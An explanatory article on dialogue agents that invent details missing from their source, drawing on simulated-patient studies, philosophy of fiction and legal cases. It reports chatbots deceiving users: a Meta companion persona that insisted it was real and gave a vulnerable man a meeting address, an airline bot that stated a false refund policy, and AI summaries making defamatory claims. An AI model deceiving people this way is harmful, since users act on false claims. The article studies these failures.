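# Letting a dialogue agent invent missing details and store them for consistency

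## What happens when a dialogue agent is asked something its source does not say?

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many play a part, such as a patient for medical students to interview, a game character, a companion, or a company's service desk. The builder writes down what the agent needs for the part, but users eventually ask about something the builder left out. The agent usually makes up an answer. Builders then have to decide whether to allow this, and whether to save the made-up detail so that later answers agree with it. Most of the direct evidence on both questions comes from medical training.

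*A Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT)–Powered Chatbot as a Simulated Patient* (Holderried, Stegemann-Philipps and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot built for medical students to practise history taking, the interview in which a doctor asks about symptoms, past illnesses, family and habits. The students typed their questions, and the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, answered as Ferdinand Wunderlich, a fictitious patient whose profile the researchers had written. Wunderlich is 48, works in the finance department of a municipal hospital and has two sons, aged 8 and 6. He has lost 10 kg in six weeks, feels sick after large meals, is tired all the time and drinks 4 to 5 litres of water a day. He has been allergic to penicillin since childhood.

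Suppose a student asks him whether he has any allergies. The profile contains the answer: penicillin. The student then asks how much he drinks in a week. No line of the profile gives a weekly figure, but 4 to 5 litres a day comes to 28 to 35 litres a week, so the profile settles the matter all the same. Then comes "Have you been on vacation recently?", a question the researchers give as an example of one their script did not cover. The profile has nothing on travel and nothing from which an answer would follow. (Holderried and colleagues later listed travel abroad among the topics that the script should have included.)

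The profile is the *source* here, the text the agent should answer from. For a customer service agent, the source might be the company's refund policy. An answer is *grounded* if the source states or implies its factual content, so "penicillin" and "about 30 litres" are both grounded. A *gap* is a point on which the source neither states nor implies an answer, such as recent travel in Wunderlich's profile. His allergy is an *authored fact* because the people who wrote the case put it there. If the chatbot answers the vacation question with two weeks in Portugal, the trip is an *invented fact*, a detail the agent makes up to fill the gap.

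A dialogue agent can also invent a negative answer. Holderried and colleagues classed as fictitious an answer in which the patient said they had not travelled recently because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The profile supports this answer no better than the one about Portugal, although it sounds more cautious.

Telling a gap from an implied answer is also harder than the arithmetic about drinking makes it look. The chatbot answered that nobody had done any laboratory tests so far, and the researchers counted this as implicit in the script, presumably because Wunderlich is seeing a new general practitioner for the first time. A stricter reader could count it as a gap.

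Authored and invented details often appear in the same sentence. In *A Language Model–Powered Simulated Patient With Automated Feedback for History Taking*, Holderried, Stegemann-Philipps and colleagues (2024) moved the patient to the newer model GPT-4. When a student asked the patient whether anyone around him was ill, the chatbot answered that both sons were fit and that his wife had not been feeling sick either. The sons come from the authored profile, but the chatbot invented their good health, and the short published version of the profile doesn't mention a wife. The student could not tell from the wording which details were authored and which were invented.

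### Why a gap does not stop the answer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks), called the *prompt*, and computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. In symbols, the model is a conditional probability distribution P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a program uses this distribution to produce conversation. The program draws one token, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this until the answer is complete.

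The prompt for Wunderlich's case began by greeting him by name, then instructed the model to act as a patient and not to assist the user. Next came the case, with a list of topics and possible answers, and a request to keep replies short. The student's question followed, and the program added the patient's name and a colon after it. The most likely text after a name and a colon is something that person would say, and Holderried and colleagues found that this small addition did more than their instructions to keep the model in its role.

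When the student asks about allergies, the prompt already contains the word "penicillin" in the right place, and that word should get most of the probability. If the student asks about a vacation instead, the prompt favours no particular answer. The model still assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program still draws one. If it draws "Yes", the tokens after it have to fit a yes, and a destination will probably follow. This program never looks the answer up, so it cannot detect that the answer is missing.

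A dialogue agent can answer "I don't know", and sometimes does, but several things make that answer less likely. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) separates the regularities in text, such as spelling and grammar, from one-off details, such as a particular person's birthday. A model can learn the regularities, but it cannot work out a birthday from any pattern. After initial training, it may still invent a well-formed date to complete "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". Later training reduces this habit, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. Failing to detect that information is missing is only part of the problem. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often answer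 even when their internal activations carry a signal that the question is unanswerable.

Role-play is another reason an agent may invent an answer. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the most plausible continuation is what one would expect from the person the prompt describes. A 48-year-old man like Wunderlich can be expected to know whether he has been on vacation, so "I don't know" would be out of character. Unlike a guess at Kalai's birthday, which is right or wrong, an answer about Wunderlich's summer has no fact to match until somebody writes one.

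The student hears no change of tone when the agent invents a detail. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) explains that the same mechanism produces accurate and fabricated content with the same fluency. It uses the field's usual term, *hallucination*, for confident fabrication and treats it as a normal consequence of generating plausible text, not as a malfunction.

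### Where the invented detail goes

After the chatbot mentions Portugal, the model keeps no record of it. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", so continuing a conversation requires sending the earlier turns again with the new question. Holderried and colleagues' program sent the complete chat history every time. The next prompt therefore contained Portugal as text, just as it contained the penicillin allergy, and the model could use both.

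Until the agent has written a detail down, it has no fixed version of that detail to stay consistent with. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which the agent is supposed to think of an object for the user to guess. Unlike a human player, the agent doesn't pick an object at the start. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the agent sometimes names a different object. Similarly, before the student asks about Wunderlich's vacation, the profile is compatible with many possible trips and with no trip at all. Shanahan and colleagues add in a footnote that this shortcoming is easy to overcome, for example by having the agent record a specific object in a monologue that the user does not see.

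How long a record kept in the conversation itself lasts depends on the *context window*, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once, including the answer it is writing. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists up to a million tokens for several of its Claude models, or about 750,000 words by Sharpton and colleagues' rule of thumb of 0.75 English words to a token. An interview with a medical student would fit many times over, so the context window may well be all the memory the agent needs for a single consultation.

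This stops being enough when the conversation ends, because Tuesday's prompt won't include what Wunderlich told Monday's student unless the program adds it. According to Anthropic, a model's accuracy and recall also get worse as a very long conversation fills its context window, and some chat interfaces drop the oldest text first. Builders also have reasons to send less than the window can hold. In *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios*, Mohta, Sethi and colleagues (2026) considered it impractical to pass the whole history of a long psychiatric consultation to the model at every turn. Their simulated patient's model receives only the 12 most recent exchanges and brief notes, sorted by topic, on what the patient has disclosed so far, including details that were never in the profile.

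Those notes are an example of a *memory store*, a record outside the model, such as a file or database, from which a program copies facts into later prompts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) survey such systems in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* and divide the work into three operations. Formation extracts something worth keeping from what has just happened. Evolution fits it in with the existing entries, which can involve merging duplicates, resolving conflicts or deleting entries. *Retrieval* selects the entries that bear on the current question. Only the selected entries reach the model, so if a search for "vacation" misses the entry about Portugal, that entry can't affect the reply.

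Programs that retrieve text for a language model have traditionally drawn on a fixed collection of documents that other people wrote. Hu and colleagues contrast this with agent memory, which keeps adding material from the agent's own activity. Saving a fact from the agent's own answer is called *write-back*, and it can store invented facts alongside the authored ones.

### Two risks that pull against each other

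An invented fact may conflict with the authored facts, whatever follows from them, or anything the user has told the agent. It may also conflict with the agent's later answers.

Wunderlich's profile mentions several minor infections in recent months. If a student asks what he took for them, the chatbot might answer "amoxicillin". That is an ordinary answer for a patient to give, but amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, so it conflicts with the known fact that he is allergic to penicillin. The chatbot could also contradict itself with two inventions that would each be fine alone, such as telling one student about two weeks in Portugal and the next that he has not had a vacation in years.

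Storing the invented detail directly addresses self-contradiction. The program saves the trip to Portugal and retrieves it when the next student asks about travel, so the model can answer consistently. Hu and colleagues make the more general point that a persistent record of an agent's own commitments helps it avoid contradictions.

Storing invented details also preserves errors such as the amoxicillin. If the program doesn't store it, the error spoils one conversation, and the next student who asks will quite possibly get a different, harmless answer. If the program does store it, the error comes back whenever a question about infections or antibiotics retrieves it. The prompt then contains both a penicillin allergy and a course of amoxicillin, and unless the program marks where each came from, the model has little basis for telling which one a doctor wrote. Later inventions will tend to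 fit the stored one. If a student asks what happened when he took the drug, the patient may say he tolerated it well, which casts doubt on the allergy itself. The error is also harder for a teacher to spot in the transcripts, because the same wrong account repeated ten times looks like part of the case, whereas two different accounts would have looked suspicious.

An obvious precaution is to check invented details before saving them. *Patient-Zero* (2025) describes a simulated patient with a checker that compares each answer with the stored facts, rejects contradictions and saves compatible new details. Such a check should catch the amoxicillin if the checker gets the pharmacology right. It may not catch the three weeks in a malaria region, because the trip contradicts nothing in the profile. But Wunderlich is exhausted and losing weight, so a student who hears about the trip may reasonably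 look for an infection, even though his great thirst is an important symptom of high blood sugar. An invented detail can therefore undermine what the case is meant to teach, which the source may not state.

### Which agents face the problem

Simulated patients are the best-studied case. *PatientAct* (2026), on simulated clients for therapists in training, attributes improvisation in early systems to thin profiles that gave the model a few demographic details and a complaint, so it had to make up the rest, including the client's beliefs. A fuller profile leaves fewer gaps, but some will remain because a student can ask anything.

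Characters in games and fiction have the same kind of gaps, and a detail such as an innkeeper's childhood is usually harmless to invent. *Staying In Character* (2026) deals with a further problem, in which agents state facts that are true in the story but that their character could not know. For example, a detective might name the murderer in the first chapter. A companion chatbot may talk to the same person for months, and that person will remember what it said. Contradicting itself therefore does more harm than it would in a single interview, and the context window alone is less likely to be enough to keep it consistent.

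A customer service agent differs from all of these because a fact missing from its source may still exist. If the policy document doesn't cover refunds for a cancelled trip, the company may still have a rule, and the customer is asking about that rule. An invented answer could only be right by luck, and if the agent saved it to a shared memory store, the next customer would get it too.

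## When is an invented answer acceptable, and when is it a false statement?

An invented refund rule can be false because the company has a real one. Wunderlich is fictional, so there is no real answer to where he spent the summer, and an invented one is wrong only if it contradicts details already established in the case.

This distinction largely determines when an agent may invent details. Applying it takes some care, though, because a fictional person has many properties that nobody wrote down, and most agents mix fiction with real things.

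### What is true in a story beyond its text

Philosophers of fiction have studied similar gaps. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, proposed reading a sentence such as "Holmes lives in Baker Street" as if it began with "in the Holmes stories". The difficulty is deciding which other sentences are true with that prefix. For example, Conan Doyle never mentions Holmes's liver, but in the stories Holmes surely has one.

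Lewis's account uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. Take all the worlds in which somebody tells a story F as known fact and not as fiction. On the first of Lewis's two analyses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, "in F, φ" is true if some such world where φ holds differs less from our actual world, on balance, than any such world where φ fails. (Lewis treats stories that no possible world could match separately.)

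If Wunderlich's profile takes the place of F, then he has a liver in the case too, because a world where he has one is closer to ours than any world where a man without one works in hospital finance. But some worlds that fit the profile contain his trip to Portugal and others don't, and nothing about our world makes either kind closer. So in the case it is neither true that he went nor true that he stayed at home.

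However, the analysis makes too many facts true in a story. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at the battle of Austerlitz, that is also true in the Holmes stories. The analysis can also undermine a plot. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake climbed down a bell-rope and killed the victim. Many readers think Doyle had in mind a real species that can't climb ropes. If they're right, the analysis implies that Holmes got the case wrong.

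Lewis therefore offered another version, which replaces the actual world with the worlds that match the overt beliefs of the author's community. A belief is overt if nearly everyone holds it, nearly everyone thinks that nearly everyone holds it, and so on. The comparison must favour φ from every one of these belief worlds. This version avoids the problems with Napoleon's hairs and Holmes, but it oddly makes it true that God exists in a Victorian novel that never touches on religion, because Victorian England was overtly theistic.

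The choice between the two analyses matters for a patient case. Suppose doctors discover next year that a common drug causes weight loss. Under the first analysis, it was true all along in Wunderlich's case that the drug has this effect, while under the second it is not true, because nobody believed it when the researchers wrote him. A teacher would probably want the case to reflect what doctors know on the day the student takes it, which neither analysis matches exactly.

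### Details that no story settles

Lewis thought it "absurd" to suppose that there are answers to questions such as whether Holmes has an odd or an even number of hairs when he first meets Watson, or what Inspector Lestrade's blood type is. In *Fictional Reality*, Blumberg and Holguín (2024) explain the reasoning behind this standard view before arguing against it. Let □p mean "in the fiction, p", and let it be true if and only if p holds in every world compatible with what the fiction settles. Let V be "Wunderlich went on vacation". He goes on vacation in some compatible worlds, so □(not V) is false. He doesn't in others, so □V is false too. But in every world he either goes or doesn't, so □(V or not V) is true. It is therefore true in the fiction that he either went on vacation or didn't, although it is not true in the fiction that he went, or that he didn't.

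Blumberg and Holguín find this hard to reconcile with how people think about stories. Their main example is the television series *JAG*, which ended with a coin in mid-air, tossed to decide which of two engaged officers would resign and follow the other abroad. A viewer can sensibly wonder how the coin landed, or put the odds of heads at one half. If the standard view were right, a well-informed viewer would know that "it landed heads" and "it landed tails" are both false, and would have nothing to wonder about. They conclude that a story picks out one complete world, in which the coin landed one way and Holmes has a definite number of hairs. Nobody can know which world it is, not even the author. They accept that the selection of that world is largely arbitrary, which is a serious drawback, and many philosophers would rather explain away the wondering.

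The dispute matters less than one might expect for somebody building a simulated patient. On the standard view, there is no fact about Wunderlich's summer, while on the rival view there is one that nobody can know. Either way, the chatbot has nothing to look up and no record that could prove it wrong.

Authors often add to their stories and revise them. Blumberg and Holguín give the example of Vince Gilligan, the creator of *Breaking Bad*, who meant to kill off Jesse Pinkman near the end of the first season but changed his mind. One can describe this as Gilligan moving to a new version of the story, or as a single story whose truths change over time. Both descriptions also fit an agent's invention. The case leaves the vacation open until the agent answers "Portugal", and then there is a version of the case that includes a trip there.

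### How far the agent can act as an author

This works only if the agent has an author's standing. *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (Lewis, 1983) adopts Kendall Walton's picture of storytelling as a cooperative game of make-believe. The storyteller pretends to pass on information, the audience pretends to learn it, and shared conventions govern both. A medical student who interviews Wunderlich knowingly plays such a game. The people who wrote the case gave the chatbot part of the storyteller's role by letting it improvise.

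The case writers let the agent invent missing details, but it must not contradict the facts they wrote. Readers can tolerate contradictions in fiction. Conan Doyle put Watson's war wound in the shoulder in one place and in the leg in another, and Lewis came to prefer the view that each location is true in the stories but the combination is not, since Watson has only one wound. But a student can't reliably choose an antibiotic for a patient who reports a penicillin allergy in one answer and says in another that they took amoxicillin without trouble.

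The agent speaks as the patient, and patients are not always right. Lewis discusses a song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who boasts of being the best at everything. Within the song's story, these boasts are lies. Similarly, if Wunderlich tells a student that he hardly drinks alcohol, the answer establishes only that he said so. The case writers decide whether it is true, and they may want a patient who understates his drinking.

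### When the true answer exists somewhere else

A customer service chatbot does not have this freedom to invent details. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot there told Moffatt that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and that a customer who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, where the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 (Canadian) for two flights, applied well within the 90 days, and got no refund.

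In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided largely for Moffatt. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers also did not accept that Moffatt should have found the right page, since customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest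 and fees.

The decision does not establish that the chatbot hallucinated, though people often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and an employee may have typed in an outdated reply years before. The source of the error made no legal difference. The damages equal the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost, so Moffatt received roughly the amount the chatbot had promised. But Moffatt won because the promise was false. The chatbot's answer did not become airline policy the way an invented detail like Portugal can become part of Wunderlich's summer.

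The Regional Court of Munich went further on 9 June 2026, holding Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. According to Heaton's *You can't blame the AI* (2026), the summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, though these connections appeared in none of the cited sources. Google argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as "the defendant's own statements". Google is contesting the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026), so a higher court may narrow it.

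In July 2026, a US court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false statements its AI made about him, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. The decision does not settle whether Google is liable.

### Fiction with real things in it

A simulated patient can still make false claims about real medicine. If Wunderlich tells a student that he took amoxicillin last winter, the claim is about his fictional history, and its only fault is that it conflicts with his penicillin allergy. But if he adds that amoxicillin is safe for people who are allergic to penicillin, the claim is about a real drug, and it is false and dangerous no matter who makes it.

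Lewis describes an understanding between some authors and their readers that, on general questions, the story will not depart from what the author takes to be true. Readers can then learn about the world from a novel, though they can also pick up the author's errors. Medical simulation depends on this understanding far more than novels do, because the student is there to learn medicine. Real patients do hold false beliefs about drugs, and a teacher may include one in the case to see whether the student notices. The teacher knows about that belief and can correct it afterwards, but nobody is ready to correct one that the chatbot made up during the interview.

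A simulated patient based on a real medical record is harder to classify. Suppose the teachers change the name and the record doesn't mention travel. The actual patient either went abroad or didn't, so a true answer exists, even if nobody at the medical school could find it. Is an invented trip a false statement?

The nearest equivalents in literature are books that mix fact and invention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys philosophers' disagreement about how to classify them. Tacitus put made-up battle scenes into the *Histories*, and Edmund Morris's authorised biography of Ronald Reagan has a fictional narrator. Under Gregory Currie's theory, the *Histories* contains so much invention that Tacitus counts as a writer of fiction. Others call such books non-fiction with invented patches. Stacie Friend treats fiction and non-fiction as broad genres that guide how readers interpret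 a work. For her, made-up material counts towards classing a work as fiction rather than non-fiction. Genres can also change over time, since embellishments like those of Tacitus were once normal in history writing.

Friend's approach suits the record-based patient best. The trip is part of the exercise if the teachers present the interview as an exercise with a character, but it is a false statement about somebody's medical history if they present it as what this patient told the hospital. An invented answer would also be a false statement to a researcher who uses the simulation to find out whether better questions would have led to an earlier diagnosis, and it would corrupt the result.

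An agent that plays a historical person has less freedom to invent than its audience may suppose. Napoleon had a definite number of hairs at Austerlitz, and although nobody will ever learn it, the agent can't settle the question by making up a number. A museum visitor will forgive an invented remark about the weather, but an invented order to a marshal is more serious because a pupil may copy it into an essay. An agent that plays a living person can also injure that person, as the Starbuck suit illustrates, and the person can contradict it.

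### Characters who already have a canon

Many questions about established fictional characters have correct answers. A builder might write a short profile of Sherlock Holmes and leave out his address. If a user asks for it and the agent invents a flat in Camden, the agent is wrong, because the canon (Conan Doyle's published stories) already gives his address. The same answer would be fine for a newly created detective.

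Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *FURINA*, had language models play 20 characters, half of them established and half newly made, in group conversations in English and Chinese. A judge model compared each answer with one from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gave credit only if it was at least as good. Every model they compared scored higher with established characters. In English, OpenAI's o3 scored 49.9 out of 100 with established characters and 37.4 with new ones, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.5 and 26.4. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that an established character such as Holmes appears many times in a model's training data, whereas for a new character the model has only the profile in the prompt.

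The errors differ accordingly. With an established character, they count it as a hallucination when the model misstates something it should know from training. With a new character, they count a departure from the profile and the conversation. The scores themselves are weak evidence about invention, since they also reward lively conversation, and five characters of each kind per language is a small sample. Still, the division is useful to a builder. Checking a new character means comparing answers with a page or two of text, while checking Holmes means comparing them with all the stories, most of which the builder has not put in the prompt. (What Holmes himself should know at a given point in the plot is a separate problem.)

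A canon's owner can change it in ways that an agent can't. Conan Doyle let readers believe Holmes was dead in 1893 and brought him back in 1903, and the philosophy blog Aesthetics for Birds asks whether "Holmes is dead" was true at each date. If the sentence was already false in 1893, its truth depended on a story Doyle had not yet written. Whatever the right answer, the change came from Doyle's later story. By contrast, a language model that made Kim Kitsuragi confess to the murder in the detective game *Disco Elysium* would wreck the plot, according to *Reconceptualizing LLM-Induced Hallucinations as Game Features* (Vi, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

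One argument for accepting invented answers in games is that players judge them by the game's own logic, not by comparison with the real world, so designers can build games that accommodate them. In one example game, an unstable, obsessive girlfriend has locked the player in a room. The player knows almost nothing about the world outside, so they can take anything strange the model makes up as either a fact about that world or a sign of the girlfriend's state of mind.

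### Virj and the way across town

The distinction between the fictional and the real has mostly worked so far, but it fails for a game character called Virj. The novelist Neal Stephenson began working on him at the end of 2022 with Inworld AI, which makes software for computer-driven characters. In *Virj*, Stephenson describes him as a virtual assistant in Vertex 4, a city in the virtual world of the novel *Snow Crash*. Virj discovers that he is named after the Roman poet Virgil, Dante's guide through hell, and absorbs the works of both poets into his personality.

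An early text version of Virj ran on GPT-3 and produced a great deal of nonsense about nuns, bull sharks and the goddess Juno. Stephenson didn't mind, because the team wanted entertainment, not information. In his backstory, Virj had been thrown together in a hurry from bits of other projects, which made him an unreliable narrator, so a few glitches suited him.

Directions, however, had to be accurate, because Virj's job was to show visitors around Vertex 4 and his creators had maps of the city. The team tried training the model on large numbers of generated sentences about the city's layout, but this didn't work well. Stephenson compares it to teaching a model Manhattan by listing every pair of street numbers, when a trivial program could tell whether 45th Street is uptown from 23rd. The team then planned to have the game engine handle spatial questions, since it already tracks every object's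 position.

Stephenson wanted Virj to be accurate about the streets of Vertex 4, an imaginary place, but free to improvise about Dante and Virgil, who were real people. This was surely the right choice. The makers had already decided where the streets were, so a player who followed wrong directions would end up in the wrong place, while players would do nothing with an invented detail about Dante except enjoy it. A rule requiring accuracy only about real things would have had the opposite effect, restricting what Virj said about the poets, much of which scholars can check, and letting it make up directions.

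### An address that a user believed

Users of companion chatbots may believe the fiction. "Big sis Billie" was a character Meta offered on Facebook Messenger, a variant of a persona it had made with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) describes its romantic chats with Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef from New Jersey. He was 76 and had cognitive impairments, according to the law review article *Stealing Hearts* (2026). The chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was real, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. In March 2025 he packed a bag and set off in the dark to catch a train. He fell near a parking lot, injured his head and neck, and died after three days on life support.

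An invented address is harmless when it belongs to a character in a novel. Here, the chatbot gave one to a man as a place to meet a woman who didn't exist. The chatbot did more damage by claiming to be real, because that removed the shared pretence that makes an invented address harmless. Meta's chats opened with a warning that information might be inaccurate, but that doesn't tell the user that the whole person is made up.

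Reuters also saw Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, which did not require advice to be accurate. One example of an acceptable answer was that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer by poking the stomach with "healing quartz crystals". The standards did not restrict bots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet in person. After Reuters asked questions, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic role-play with children and said it was revising the document.

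New York and Maine require disclosure that a chatbot is not a real person, The Independent reports. In New York, the bot must tell users this at the start of a conversation and every three hours. Such reminders directly contradict a bot's claim to be real, but they do less to correct an invented address or a promise to meet, which a confused or hopeful user may still believe.

### Two questions to ask about a detail

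Before letting an agent invent a detail, a builder can ask who has the authority to decide it and whether anyone will act on it outside the fiction.

Whether an agent may invent an answer depends mainly on who has the authority to decide it. The people who wrote the case can decide the details of Wunderlich's vacation, so if they left them open and let the chatbot improvise, it can answer in their place. Conan Doyle chose Holmes's address and the airline sets its bereavement fares, so an agent can only report them. Nobody has the authority to decide whether amoxicillin is a penicillin. When someone else has that authority, an invention may still be tolerable if everyone involved treats it as play, as with Virj on Dante.

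An invented answer is unacceptable if someone might act on it outside the fiction, and this can hold even when an author has permitted the invention. A companion chatbot may say it grew up in Lisbon if its makers allow it to have a past, but it may not offer to wait at the station at six, because someone might go there to meet it.

Whether an invented detail is acceptable also depends on the setting. If the agent invents a three-week stay in a malaria region for Wunderlich during a practice interview, the student spends some time on the wrong diagnosis, and the teacher can explain afterwards. In a graded examination, the same invention can make one student lose marks that the next student keeps, so the examiners would have to decide where Wunderlich has travelled before the first student begins.

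## How often do agents invent details, and how plausible are they?

Holderried and colleagues made the earliest count of invented answers in the study that introduced Wunderlich. They let 28 students question him for as long as they liked, which produced 826 question-answer pairs. One researcher checked every pair, discussing doubtful cases with a colleague, and noted whether the profile covered the question and whether the answer used information stated in the profile, information implied by it, or fiction.

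The profile did not cover 195 of the questions, nearly a quarter. GPT-3.5 answered 110 of these (56%) with fictitious information. In the other 85 answers, it used material that the profile either stated (36) or implied (49). If the profile did imply answers to those 49 questions, they were not gaps in the sense used here, and GPT-3.5 invented details for more than 56% of the true gaps. It is unclear how often GPT-3.5 admitted that it didn't know, because the researchers had no category for that.

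The chatbot also invented details in 11 of 112 answers to questions that the profile partly covered, and in 6 of 499 answers to questions that the profile explicitly covered. When students made remarks without asking anything, 8 of the 21 replies contained fiction. Altogether, about one answer in six was fictitious.

The researchers then split up the pairs that dealt with several things at once, so the totals are slightly higher. They rated how plausible each answer was for this particular patient.

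| What the answer used | Answers | Implausible | Share implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something the profile states | 578 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Something the profile implies | 136 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Fiction | 140 | 11 | 7.9% |

Fictitious answers were more than twenty times as likely to be implausible as answers taken from the profile's explicit content, though the exact ratio is unreliable because only two of the profile-based answers were implausible. Most inventions were still plausible. The researchers considered 71 of the 140 relevant or highly specific to the case, so a student could easily have used them to work out a diagnosis.

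The two answers that the researchers rated worst were both classed as fictitious, but neither is a typical invention. In one, a student asked what a physical examination would show, and the chatbot dropped its role and described itself as a language AI. In the other, it miscalculated how much Wunderlich drinks in a week, an amount that the profile implies. Without these two, 9 of 138 fictitious answers (6.5%) were implausible.

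### Why Wunderlich eats a balanced diet

Besides those two, the researchers rated 14 answers "rather implausible" and attributed half of these to *social desirability*, the tendency to give answers that make the speaker look good. Wunderlich is overweight, has tried diets without success and is not physically active. Yet when students asked about his eating habits, he repeatedly described a diet that matched health advice. He said in one answer that he ate "quite balanced" meals, and in another that he had exercised regularly until his complaints stopped him.

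Holderried and colleagues suggest that the model applied a general rule about healthy eating instead of inferring what would best explain this man's condition. The prompt contained the relevant facts, but the model had to connect them to a question about breakfast. They conclude that a case needs to state a patient's traits explicitly, especially socially undesirable ones.

Real patients also flatter themselves. A doctor who hears an overweight man call his diet balanced would not be surprised, and would ask what he had for dinner yesterday. A good follow-up question may bring out what a real patient ate, but Wunderlich has no actual diet behind the flattering one, so more questions from the student only produce more invention. A teacher who wants a patient to gloss over his eating habits has to include his actual habits in the case.

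Seven answers from one patient are not much evidence of a general tendency, but a later study with GPT-4o, described below, includes a similar answer. A patient with diabetes claimed to manage it partly with "a healthy diet and regular monitoring", although the case included no such diet. The raters found the answer reasonable.

Simulated patients can also err in the opposite direction. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares 17 models playing psychiatric patients with real people who filled in the same questionnaires. On the PHQ-9, which adds up answers about nine symptoms of depression, the simulated patients reported more of these symptoms than real people with the same total score. They also scored above the range for their assigned severity, and neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning removed the problem.

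When a profile gives only a severity level, the model has to fill in the individual symptoms, which is also a kind of invention. The results for diet and depression may have a common cause. The model answers questions about food with textbook advice and questions about depression with the textbook list of symptoms, and it tends to miss the odd, incomplete combination that a particular person has.

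### Have newer models improved?

When Holderried and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-4 and 106 students, they found no implausible answers among the 410 question-answer pairs they rated. But GPT-4 rarely needed to invent details, because the profile failed to cover only 13 of those questions (3%), compared with 23% in the earlier study. The researchers may have filled some of the gaps when they revised the case, and each student had only eight minutes, which left less time for unusual questions.

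Thirteen questions are too few to show whether GPT-4 invents more plausible details than GPT-3.5. If GPT-4 had invented details as often as GPT-3.5, it would have done so in about seven answers (13 × 0.56). At GPT-3.5's 7.9% rate of implausible inventions, fewer than one of those would have been implausible. The researchers did not report how many of GPT-4's answers were invented.

The closest thing to a replication is *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* (Trewren, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2025), in which four trainee anaesthetists put 547 questions to five surgical patients simulated by GPT-4o. In 79 answers (14%), the model added details that were not in the case, such as a 20-year smoking history or a pain score of 8 out of 10. The two people who had edited the cases judged all 79 additions medically reasonable. The only faulty answers were four in which the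 model claimed not to have information that was in the case, such as the patient's height and weight.

That 14% is close to the one in six for GPT-3.5, but this is partly a coincidence. Trewren and colleagues had encouraged the model to add details to the patient's history that did not affect the core issues of the case. The share also depends on how many questions the case leaves open. They did not report how many of those open questions the model declined to answer, so their study has no figure to compare with the 56%.

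They reported a hallucination rate of zero because they counted an invented detail as a hallucination only if it was medically unreasonable. By that standard, most of Wunderlich's inventions wouldn't count either. *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education* (Li and Lutfi, 2026) reviewed 39 studies and found reported hallucination rates between 0.31% and 5%, but the studies used inconsistent measures. A rate of 1% may mean that the simulated patient almost never invents details, or that it constantly invents sensible ones.

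The simulated patient in *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) is instructed to call information unknown if its profile does not contain it. Three annotators checked 265 replies and found that two (0.75%) contradicted the profile. That rate is low, but it excludes invented details that are consistent with the profile, such as a trip to Portugal that the profile never mentions.

In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), a judge model compared 8,210 medical concepts in simulated patients' replies with the patients' profiles, and labelled 1.1% inaccurate and 2.3% unsupported. However, the judge was not very good at recognising unsupported claims. Its F1 score against human annotators was 0.58, where 1 would mean that it found every such claim and raised no false alarms.

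No published study appears to have repeated the original count with a 2026 model without restrictions on its answers, partly because builders have begun to give their simulated patients explicit rules for handling missing details. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), for instance, the patient may add a minimal detail only when it would be clearly implausible for a patient not to know it. Such rules are sensible, but they make it hard to tell whether a lower rate of invention comes from the model or from the instructions.

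### Inventing is not the same as saying too much

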